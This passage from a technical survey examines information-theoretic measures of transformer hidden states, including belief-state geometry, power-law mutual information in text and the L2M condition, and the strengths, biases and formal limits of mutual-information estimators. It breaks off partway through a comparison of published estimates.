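This result is less informative than it sounds because the third term compares the readout with the best possible prediction from the state. The best predictor could recover the entire context, even from layer 1, and then apply perfect knowledge of the language. The exact split therefore counts everything the upper layers fail to compute as readout error, even though the readout is only a normalisation and a matrix.

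Suppose the two contexts in the example give states that differ by one millionth in a single coordinate. For the predictions to be correct, the difference between the two tokens' scores must change by 4.39 from one state to the other. Ignoring normalisation, the two tokens' weights on that coordinate must then differ by about 4.4 million. With ordinary weights, the readout gives nearly the same probabilities for both contexts, and the 0.531 bit counts as the readout's error. If rounding then makes the two states equal, the same 0.531 bit counts as information lost from the state, although the predictions have hardly changed. For nearly identical states, how the loss is split between the two terms therefore depends on numerical precision, not on how well the model predicts.

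Exact representation loss occurs when the architecture excludes part of the text. For example, no readout can recover a name that appeared only before GPT-2's 1,024-token context window.

Within the window, representation loss is a useful idea only relative to a limited readout. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) further divides the readout's error into two parts. For a given family of readouts, the first part is the gap between the best possible prediction and the best prediction the family can make. The second is the gap between the family's best prediction and that of the fitted readout. If the family consists of linear readouts, the first part measures predictive information that is in the state but that no linear readout can use. A poor probe result may come from either part, so it does not prove that the information is absent.

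### Information in the model's own predictions

The loss terms involve the true probabilities of text, which nobody knows. If we replace the actual next token with a token X̂ sampled from the model's prediction, we know all the probabilities we need. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, shows that

I(Cₜ;X̂) = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction).

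The average prediction is the distribution of X̂ when the context is unknown, so its entropy is H(X̂). The average entropy of the separate predictions is H(X̂|Cₜ), and the difference is, by definition, the mutual information I(Cₜ;X̂). The last hidden state gives the same value, I(hₜᴸ;X̂), because the context determines that state and the model computes X̂ from it.

If two equally likely contexts give the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.469 bit, so the context provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bit of information about what follows. This equals the loss from merging the two contexts in the table, because merging them removes all the information that distinguishes their predictions.

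Like any mutual information, this value depends on which contexts we sample. If the first context makes up nine tenths of the sample, the average prediction is (0.82, 0.18), with an entropy of 0.680 bit, and the mutual information falls to 0.211 bit. With N equally likely contexts, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ N bits. A small random sample also tends to underestimate the value for the whole corpus, because the average of fewer predictions is less spread out.

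Shim computed both entropies on the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using 1,000 overlapping windows at each context length. Subtracting one from the other gives the following information in bits:

| Tokens in the window | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 600 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

All the windows come from one passage of 1,600 tokens. The ceiling for 1,000 windows is just under 10 bits. Shim repeated the Llama measurement on three blocks of target tokens, and the information stayed within 0.1 bit at both 3 and 600 tokens. All three blocks came from the same book, so this is weak evidence about other texts.

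With 600 tokens of context, Llama's predictions had an average entropy of only 0.12 bit. Shim takes this as a sign that the model memorised the book during training. Because the model almost always gives nearly all the probability to one token, the 7.6 bits mostly reflect how varied the passage's tokens are.

With three tokens of context, Llama's predictions were much more spread out than those of the smaller models, with an average entropy of 11.6 bits compared with 5.5 and 6.3. Its low score therefore reflects how Llama responds to short fragments rather than how well three tokens of English predict the next. The formula measures how much predictions vary with the context, whether or not they are correct. If the next token were a fair coin toss after both contexts in the example, a model that predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would still score 0.531 bits, even though the context would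 give no information about the next token.

### Belief states

A state that is enough to predict the next token may not be enough to predict the tokens after it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. The source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between internal states and emits a token at each move. It has three internal states, one for each position in the pattern, called source states here to distinguish them from a transformer's hidden states.

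An observer who knows the pattern but not the current place starts by giving each place a probability of 1/3. These probabilities form a vector η, the observer's belief state. After each token x, the observer updates it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the source emits x and moves from state i to state j. The denominator is the total probability of x, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

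After "01" the observer is certain that the random bit comes next. After "10" the next token is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1. The next-token prediction is therefore the same in both contexts, but the token after that is certain to be 0 if the context is "01" and has a 3/4 probability of being 1 if the context is "10".

A state that preserves all predictive information must separate contexts that imply different probabilities for what follows, but it may merge the rest. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines causal states as classes of contexts with identical probabilities for every future sequence. These classes are the smallest summary of the context that is sufficient for predicting the whole future.

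Training on the next token alone can reward keeping these distinctions, because a distinction that does not affect the prediction of the next token may affect the prediction of a later one. A recurrent network passes forward only a single state, so it must keep them to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier positions through attention, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers and test it experimentally.

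They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the transformer's hidden states. One source, Mess3, has three states, and its belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64 numbers in the last layer's hidden state. It worked about as well when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared.

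Another source emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented all of them linearly, but the concatenated states of all layers did. Distances between the represented belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer therefore represented more about the future than the next token. Shai and colleagues suggest that distinctions irrelevant to the next token can disappear before the readout. Given injectivity, the exact information is still there, but no longer in linear form.

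These sources had only three to five states and two or three tokens. The task also doesn't require linear representation, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or problem without it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention heads in small transformers perform a restricted, parallel version of the belief update.

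Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether a transformer uses the beliefs it represents, which the 2024 experiments did not. Their models, with 4,051 parameters, read shuffled groups of three tokens, in which one token showed the value of a cause and the other two were effects that matched it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause, two agreeing effects give 16 to 1, and two conflicting ones cancel out. The models represented these odds approximately, with larger errors for combinations withheld from training. When the researchers changed the represented belief, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

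A compressed belief can lose predictive information in practice. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a source from five parts with three dimensions each. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. When the parts were independent, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the trained model's states. Separate tracking gave worse predictions when the parts depended on each other, but the models still represented them separately early in training and added dimensions only later. The information lost by separate tracking was missing from the main directions of the states, where a simple readout could have used it.

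Evidence from more natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight internal directions arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text and compared its states with the beliefs of an ideal observer. The best layer reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the observer. A control model trained on text with random switches reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from encoding the current direction, and only about 0.08 from encoding which directions follow one another.

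Nobody knows the correct belief states for a model trained on real text. Levinson instead searched the states of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like probabilities over a few alternatives (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the combined coordinates predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature. None of three random control groups passed this test. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had a convincing effect when Levinson steered the model along it. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

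### Information between two halves of a text

The amount of information that a state must hold about the future depends on how much the past and future of a text have in common. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, measured the mutual information between the first and second halves of a text of L tokens. They found that it grows as a power of the length,

I(first half; second half) ∼ L^β, with β between 0 and 1.

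Earlier researchers often measured the mutual information between two tokens, which falls as the distance between them grows. Chen and colleagues show that this measure can be misleading. Suppose every token of a text is a copy of the first, which is drawn from M equally likely options. Any two tokens then share log M bits at any distance, which looks like a strong long-range dependence. But the two halves of the text also share only log M bits, however long the text is, so a model needs to retain just one token.

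One estimate of the information between the two halves of a text is how much having the first half as context raises, on average, the log-probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigns to the second half. A second estimate compares the probability of the second half after its own first half with its probability after the first halves of other texts. On Wikipedia and a collection of books published before 1919, both estimates followed a power law over thousands of tokens.

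Neither estimate equals the true information. The error of the first is the model's divergence from the true text distribution when it predicts the second half without seeing the first, minus its divergence when it does see the first. Both divergences add up over all tokens in the second half, so the error can grow with length. Chen and colleagues believe their estimates make β too small.

Their theorem about models concerns everything a model stores about the first half, which they call the history state z. If M is now the vocabulary size, the information between the halves of the text that the model generates satisfies

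I(first half; second half) ≤ C · dim(z) + log M,

where dim(z) is the number of values stored and C is a constant that depends on their precision. The second half depends on the first only through z and the current token. By the data processing inequality, the information cannot exceed their joint entropy, which is at most C for each stored value plus log M for the token. To reproduce the dependence found in real text at every length, a model's history state must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β. Chen and colleagues call this the L²M condition. If β were 0.5, a text 100 times as long would require a history state 10 times as large.

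A standard transformer meets the condition automatically because it stores keys and values for every token, which are the vectors that later positions use for attention. A model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector stores 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, so its history state grows in proportion to the text length L. Recurrent networks and state space models such as Mamba compress the past into a fixed amount of numbers, so they must be made larger to meet the condition for longer texts.

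A transformer's hidden state at one position has a fixed size, at most 12,288 bits for GPT-2 small at 16 bits per coordinate. If the information shared by past and future text grows without limit as the text gets longer, no single state can hold everything from the past that helps predict the rest of a long enough text. A transformer avoids this limit because later positions can also attend to positions before that one.

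Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2 and Mamba models on artificial data with power-law growth. GPT-2's error stayed steady as sequences got longer, while small Mamba models got worse and needed to be much larger to match it at 4,096 tokens. On the old books, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million did equally well early in a text, but GPT-2 did better later. These results are consistent with the condition, but they do not show that the Mamba models had filled their states, since a model can fail to learn a dependence it has room to store. The theorem does not specify the length at which a particular model must fail, and meeting the condition does not guarantee good predictions.

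### Power-law or logarithmic growth

The idea of power-law growth comes from Wolfgang Hilberg, who in 1990 reanalysed Shannon's estimates of the entropy of English. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that Hilberg had about a dozen data points and conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows roughly as √n. Chen and colleagues test a weaker version that concerns only the mutual information between two halves of a text.

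The two quantities are related. Suppose the entropy of n tokens is H(n) = hn + G(n), where h is a constant rate and G is the remainder. If the statistics are the same throughout the text, the information between its halves is

2H(n/2) − H(n) = 2G(n/2) − G(n).

The constant rate cancels. If G(n) is nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1, the result is proportional to nᵝ. If G(n) is log₂ n, the result is log₂ n − 2, so doubling the length of the text adds one bit.

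*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) found that higher-order entropies of natural language, which give more weight to frequent patterns, are compatible with growth as a power of log n at the lengths it could measure. The formula above applies to Shannon's entropy, so this result does not directly contradict the measurements in *L2M*. *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (2026), which models texts as randomly nested parts, also derives a logarithmic term, but a negative one, which is impossible for a process whose statistics are the same throughout.

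Logarithmic and power-law growth can be hard to tell apart over a limited range. From 100 to 10,000 tokens, log L doubles and L^0.2 increases 2.5 times. An exponent of 0.5 would give a tenfold increase, which should be much easier to distinguish from logarithmic growth. The estimates in *L2M* therefore favour a power law, as long as the language model's error does not cause the growth. If growth were logarithmic, a fixed-size state would be enough for far longer texts.

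A source with a fixed number of states cannot produce either kind of growth. *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011) notes that the data processing inequality keeps the information between past and future finite for such a source. That information is at most the logarithm of the number of source states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for Mess3. The belief-state experiments on such sources therefore do not test how a transformer performs when the relevant information keeps growing.

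### Context length and generalisation

A longer context can improve predictions and also make it easier to fit peculiarities of the training data. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, study this for data in which each token depends only on the ρ tokens before it. They prove that the expected difference between test loss and training loss is at most

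(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log d) · √(τ · I(data;weights) / 2NT).

Here N is the number of training sequences, T their length, d the vocabulary size and B a limit on the size of the model's scores. τ is based on the mixing time, the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The mutual information is between the training data and the learned weights, so the theorem does not limit how much information a hidden state contains about its context.

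The factor ρ appears because changing one token affects the loss on that token and on up to ρ later tokens. A second version of the bound removes this explicit factor by using the mixing time of whole windows of ρ tokens. If training is deterministic and the weights are continuous, I(data;weights) can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. Kavian and colleagues therefore prove another version that uses a compressed copy of the weights with nearly the same gap between test and training loss. They use this version to derive explicit bounds for a linear predictor and a simple attention model, and both bounds increase with context length.

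They also trained transformers with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of short stories. Longer contexts lowered the training loss more than the test loss, so the gap between them widened. On a series of real-world measurements, the test loss fell from about 0.82 with 2 past values to 0.73 with 32, then rose slightly. Kavian and colleagues found no reliable benefit from more than about 24 hours of history. The experiments show the predicted trend but do not test the size of the bounds, because the models were more complex than those in the theorems.

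The theorems also assume a fixed memory, which limits how far they apply to language. If each token depends only on the previous ρ tokens, the past and future share at most ρ log₂ d bits, where d is the vocabulary size. For 128 tokens and the 8,000-token vocabulary of the TinyStories experiment, this limit is about 1,660 bits, regardless of the text's length. Shared information that grew as a power law of text length would eventually exceed any such limit.

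## Estimating mutual information from samples

Researchers can calculate mutual information exactly for an artificial source with a few internal states. When they study a trained transformer reading real text, they have only N sampled pairs (x, y), such as a hidden state and the token that follows it, or the states of one text at two layers. An estimator uses these pairs to approximate I(X;Y). The main families of estimators fail in different ways, so they can give very different values for the same data.

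### Counting

The plug-in estimate replaces every probability in the definition with a frequency:

Î = Σ (nₓᵧ/N) ln [N·nₓᵧ / (nₓ·nᵧ)].

Here nₓᵧ is the number of samples in which x and y occur together, and nₓ and nᵧ are the total numbers of samples with x and with y. The method needs values that repeat, so researchers first replace each hidden state with a discrete label, such as a cluster number or a learned code.

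Counting overestimates mutual information because chance coincidences look like dependence. Suppose we toss two independent fair coins twice. A quarter of the time, each coin lands once on heads and once on tails. The coins then match on both tosses or on neither, so the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

For larger samples, the plug-in entropy of a variable with K values is too low by about (K − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint variable has K² values. For two independent K-valued codes, the estimate is therefore too high by about

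(K² − 1)/2N − 2(K − 1)/2N = (K − 1)²/2N nats.

With K = 512 and N = 100,000, this formula gives an average estimate of 1.3 nats, or 1.9 bits, for codes that share no information. The formula assumes that N is much larger than the number of code combinations, but here there are 262,144 combinations and only 100,000 samples. The exact average for equally likely codes is about 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits, which is still large compared with the few bits that a context usually provides about the next token.

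One correction is to shuffle the y-values among the samples, which destroys any real dependence, and subtract the estimate for the shuffled data. Another uses the bias being proportional to 1/N. Half the data gives twice the bias, so extrapolating from subsets of different sizes gives roughly the estimate for unlimited data. Neither correction makes counting work if every state is different, as exact hidden states almost surely are for different contexts. Each state then occurs with only one y-value, so the estimate equals the entropy of the y-values. Shuffling doesn't change that entropy, so subtracting the shuffled estimate always gives zero.

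### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published a method in 2004, now called KSG, that works directly on vectors. It treats two samples as close only if both their x-values and y-values are close.

1. For each sample, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two samples is the larger of their x-distance and their y-distance.
2. Count the other samples whose x-value is closer than ε (nₓ) and those whose y-value is closer than ε (nᵧ).
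3. Average over all samples:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − mean[ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are independent, many samples are close in x but far apart in y, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly dependent, samples that are close in x are also close in y, and the counts are small.

The KSG method assumes that the probability density hardly changes within each neighbourhood. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows why this assumption fails for long vectors. If each coordinate has a range A and the density has details of size a, an accurate estimate needs many more than (A/a)ᴰ samples, where D is the total number of coordinates. For two hidden states of 768 coordinates each, even A/a = 2 would require more than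 2¹⁵³⁶ samples. The paper notes that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions. KSG estimates from N samples also cannot rise much above ln N, because the counts cannot fall much below k.

### Trained critics

A critic is a neural network T(x, y) that learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to mismatched pairs, which combine the x of one sample with the y of another. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan turns these scores into a lower bound:

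I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_mismatched[eᵀ].

To see why, multiply the probability of each mismatched pair by eᵀ and rescale the results to add up to 1. The right-hand side equals I(X;Y) minus the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to this new one, and a divergence cannot be negative. The two sides are equal when T is ln [p(x,y)/p(x)p(y)], up to a constant. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximise the right-hand side on samples. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses

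I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T] − E_mismatched[eᵀ⁻¹],

which avoids taking the logarithm of an average but gives a looser bound for most critics.

Both bounds contain an average of exponentials, which very rare pairs can dominate. Suppose Y is a copy of X, which has 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely values, so the mutual information is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Suppose also that the critic assigns a score of F when the two values match and 0 otherwise. Independently drawn values match about once in a million pairs, so a sample of 1,000 such pairs probably contains no match. The second term of the MINE formula is then ln 1 = 0, and the estimate is F. Training can raise F without limit, although the bound could never exceed 13.9 nats if it were computed with the true averages. A test set of the same size would probably not reveal the error.

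McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, calculate how much a lower bound must allow for this risk. N samples miss an outcome of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. If the critic can give such an outcome a score of F, the true average of the exponentiated scores may be as large as e^F/N. A reliable lower bound therefore cannot exceed F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N. They also found an error in the original MINE paper, which claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. A later variant, SMILE, limits the critic's scores in the second term to a fixed range, which makes the estimate steadier but means it can exceed the true value.

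InfoNCE compares each x with every y in a batch of B pairs:

Î = mean over i of ln [ exp T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ].

The numerator is also one of the B terms in the sum, so the fraction is at most B and the estimate is at most ln B nats. With a batch of 1,024, the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 10 bits, however much information the variables share. Each further bit requires doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of comparisons. InfoNCE estimates vary less than MINE estimates, but from a value near the limit we can conclude only that the true value may be higher.

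### Differences of cross-entropies

Mutual information also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), and the average loss of a predictive model is an estimate of entropy. McAllester and Stratos fit one model q(x) without y and another, q(x|y), with it, and subtract the losses:

Î = mean[−ln q(xᵢ)] − mean[−ln q(xᵢ|yᵢ)].

Each loss exceeds the corresponding entropy by a KL divergence. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore wrong by

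D(p(x)‖q(x)) − E[D(p(x|y)‖q(x|y))].

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it is too high if the model without y is the worse of the two and too low if the model with y is worse. In the second case it may be negative. *L2M* uses this method for its first estimate of the information shared by two halves of a text. V-information keeps the subtraction but defines its target relative to a stated family of predictors, which makes guarantees possible.

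The two losses are easy to measure, even when they are large. If a fixed model's loss is at most 1,000 nats on every text, a million new texts determine its average loss to within 1.6 nats, with 99 percent confidence. However, the amount by which the loss exceeds the true entropy remains unknown.

McAllester and Stratos tested the method on pairs of Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates each, for which a formula gives the mutual information. Every estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The results in nats were as follows:

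| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE's estimates went no higher than ln 128 = 4.85 nats. The comparison favours the difference of cross-entropies, because that estimator used Gaussian models and the data were also Gaussian. It did almost as well with logistic models, which don't match the data's distribution, estimating 104.16 nats in the last row. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every estimator's settings against the true mutual information, which is unknown in real applications.

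On real text, the estimated mutual information was 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, close to the correct value of zero.

For hidden states, the method works best when X is a token, because any classifier gives probabilities for tokens. Starting the difference from the entropy of the state instead requires a good density model of vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

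### Diffusion-based estimators

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. If x and y are related, knowing y makes it easier to remove noise from x, and the size of this improvement gives the mutual information between them. The estimator MINDE uses this relationship.

1. Add Gaussian noise to x, in amounts that increase with a time t.
2. Train a network to estimate the score of the noisy data, which is the gradient of the log-probability density. The score points in the direction in which noisy data become more probable.
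3. Train the same network to estimate the score when y is known.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two scores over all noise levels:

Î = ½ ∫ E‖s(xₜ,t|y) − s(xₜ,t)‖² dt.

The formula has no batch-size ceiling and no average of exponentials. However, the scores can become extremely steep as the noise approaches zero, so in practice the integral begins at a small positive time t₀ and misses any information that the noise added by then has destroyed. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, give the example of two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹. They share 10.0 nats, but adding noise with a variance of only 0.001 to both leaves 3.1 nats.

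Invertible transformations of each variable can also change the estimate, although they leave the true mutual information unchanged. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors that shared 128 nats of information, and it estimated about 100. When they invertibly transformed each coordinate to be uniformly distributed, the estimate fell to about 50. The density of a uniform variable drops abruptly at its edges, which makes the score hard to learn.

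### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

InfoNCE's formula limits how large its estimates can be, and changing the formula cannot remove every such limit. McAllester and Stratos considered any method that takes N ≥ 50 samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with probability at least 99 percent for every possible distribution. They proved that, whatever distribution the samples come from, the returned bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96 percent.

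The proof replaces a distribution that may have a very large entropy with one of limited entropy that produces almost indistinguishable samples.

1. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) ≤ H(X), so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case, because their mutual information is the largest value that any division into bins can give.
2. Sort the values of X from most to least likely. Keep the first kN² as they are, where k is a constant, and call the rest the tail. Replace the tail with kN² equally likely values that have the same total probability. The new distribution has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
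3. Under both distributions, each tail value has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). N samples form about N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any tail value appears twice is at most about 1/(2k).
4. If no tail value repeats, both distributions give the same pattern of repetitions: so many values seen once, so many seen twice, and so on. Entropy does not depend on the names of the values, so the proof considers methods that use only this pattern. Such a method returns the same numbers with the same probabilities in both cases.
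5. The guarantee must hold for the new distribution, so the method must usually return at most ln(2kN²) there. It must therefore usually do so for the original distribution too, even if the original entropy is enormous.

With k = 34, the exceptions add up to 4 percent, and ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + 4.2, which the theorem rounds up.

A million samples give a limit of 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. If each token carries 3 bits given those before it, a context of 512 tokens has an entropy of about 1,500 bits, and the exact hidden state determines every token in it. Certifying that much information without assumptions would take about 10²³⁰ samples.

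McAllester and Stratos connect the result to the limits of prediction. A high lower bound on the entropy of text would prove that no model could predict the text much better than present ones do. Samples alone cannot prove this, because they cannot rule out a regularity that nobody has found. Any model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so upper bounds don't have this problem.

Despite the theorem, a method may be accurate without a guarantee, as the difference of cross-entropies was on Gaussian data. A guarantee is also possible under assumptions about the distribution. If we know that the data are Gaussian, for example, we only need to estimate their correlations. The limit also matters less when the true value is small. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a state can carry at most about 17 bits about the next token, well below the 47-bit limit, so the theorem does not rule out a useful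 bound, although the estimate may still be inaccurate. The theorem does not apply when the probabilities are known, as they are for a model's own predictions.

### When dependence has few dimensions

Two long vectors may depend on each other through only a few underlying variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues find that trained critics can estimate mutual information reliably in this case, even with fewer samples than coordinates. In their main test, ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables shared 4 bits in total. Fixed random neural networks turned the ten variables on each side into a vector of 500 numbers. With 256 samples, their procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits.

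It starts with InfoNCE and adds three checks.

- **Stopping rule.** During training, the estimate on the training data keeps rising past the true value, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then falls. The procedure picks the point where the held-out estimate peaks and reports the training estimate from that point, because the held-out one tends to be too low.
- **Size of the critic.** The critic turns x and y into shorter vectors before comparing them. The procedure lengthens these vectors until the estimate stops rising.
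- **Sample size.** The procedure divides the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and estimates the mutual information of each part. If the averages lie on a straight line against γ, it extends the line to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data, and reports that value with an error range. If they don't, it reports failure.

The same checks worked on pairs of noisy handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The two images in each pair shared only the digit they showed, which carries 3.3 bits of information. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For pairs of noisy colour photographs that shared one of ten classes, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits when it used a fixed, pretrained image network. With everything trained from scratch, it was still rising at about 100,000 samples.

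The number of samples needed depends more on the number of underlying variables, or latent dimensions, than on the length of the vectors. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 latent dimensions, their estimate from about 100,000 samples captured only part of the information. With 500 latent dimensions, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. For a Gaussian model, they derive that the number of samples needed just to detect the dependence grows roughly as d²/I, where d is the number of latent dimensions and I is the mutual information.

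High mutual information remained difficult to estimate even with ten latent dimensions. At a true value of 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 stopped near 7 bits, and SMILE overestimated badly on large samples. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's short vectors and penalises deviations from a standard Gaussian stayed accurate. The tests only covered values up to about 10 bits.

The theory covers only Gaussian variables, and the experiments used data whose mutual information was known or tightly bounded. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that the values may fall on a straight line even when the critic is inadequate, so passing the check does not guarantee a correct estimate.

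For hidden states, the condition is plausible when the other variable is simple. In the belief-state experiments, for example, a few dimensions were enough to represent what the model had inferred about its source. The condition is less plausible when the other variable is the whole context, because an enormous number of contexts produce distinct states.

### Which estimators fail where

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics and MINDE on data with known mutual information. They generated related variables and made them more complicated with invertible transformations. They also paired real images by class or brightness. No family won everywhere:

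| Family | Did best | Did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | In low dimensions, where they were also the cheapest | On raw images, where they exceeded the time limit |
| Critics | With little shared information, or on compressed images | When the variables shared a lot of information |
| Diffusion | In high dimensions with a lot of shared information | On small samples, where they tended to overestimate |

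On pairs of raw digit images that shared 5 nats of information through their brightness, the diffusion method had an error of 0.93 nats, compared with 2.30 for MINE and 3.49 for NWJ. But on photographs compressed to 512 numbers, it became numerically unstable and produced no estimate, while the critic-based methods were within 0.05 nats of the true value at every level of mutual information tested, up to 2.3 nats.

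Methods in the same family could also disagree. KSG and WKL are both nearest-neighbour methods, but on photographs compressed to 16 numbers, KSG's error never exceeded 0.01 nats, while WKL's error always equalled the true mutual information. Foresti and colleagues didn't test the difference of cross-entropies in these experiments.

Compression helped even the neural estimators, which failed on the uncompressed photographs. This suggests reducing hidden-state vectors to fewer numbers before estimating mutual information. The estimate then covers only the information that survives compression. Abdelaleem and colleagues caution that compressing each variable separately can discard what the two share.

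Foresti and colleagues also explain why estimates level off on simple data. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). When ρ is one millionth below 1, a gap about equal to the precision of 32-bit arithmetic in their example, the formula gives 6.56 nats. When ρ is even closer to 1, a tiny error in ρ greatly changes the result. Many estimates in the benchmark levelled off near 6.56 nats.

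Any method that averages over samples can underestimate mutual information when rare pairs contribute most of it. Suppose 99 percent of pairs contribute 0.01 nat each and the other 1 percent contribute about 105 nats each. The mutual information is then about 1.06 nats, nearly all from the rare pairs. A sample of 100 pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing no rare pairs, in which case the estimate would be 0.01 nat even with a perfect critic.

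### Semantic emergence between successive layers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, applied a MINE-style critic to hidden states. (This is not the group that wrote *L2M*.) Their measure is meant to capture how much meaning a model draws from a sequence beyond its individual tokens. For a prompt of T tokens, they define

E(l) = I(hˡ⁺¹;hˡ) for the whole prompt − the average of I(hˡ⁺¹;hˡ) for each token alone.

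The first term uses the states at the last position of the prompt, after layers l and l+1. For the second term, the model processes each token as a separate one-token input. Chen and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the layer captures the collective meaning of the tokens.

Each dataset had about 300,000 or more prompts of equal length. Some prompts were lists of countries, animals or colours, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". Others were the first eight tokens of sentences from question-and-answer collections. The critic was a ten-layer network trained for up to 10,000 rounds.

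In ordinary sentences, the measure rose with each token and levelled off around the sixth. In the lists, it rose with each new item but hardly changed at the commas. It was higher for larger models, and higher for text written by language models than by people. With hidden states from GPT-2 XL, the measure at the last token was 19.4 for human text, 39.2 for text by GPT-4 and 45.3 for text by Claude 3 Opus.

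Every state from layer 1 onwards almost surely determines its prompt, so the mutual information between two successive layers is the entropy of the prompts. The exact value of semantic emergence is therefore that entropy minus the average entropy of a single token. This value depends only on the dataset, not on the model or the layer.

The lists of countries allow a direct check. Chen and colleagues used all 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 ordered lists of four countries, which have an entropy of log₂ 303,600 = 18.2 bits. Even if some prompts shared a state, the mutual information between layers could not exceed this value. The published estimates compare with the entropy as follows, in bits:

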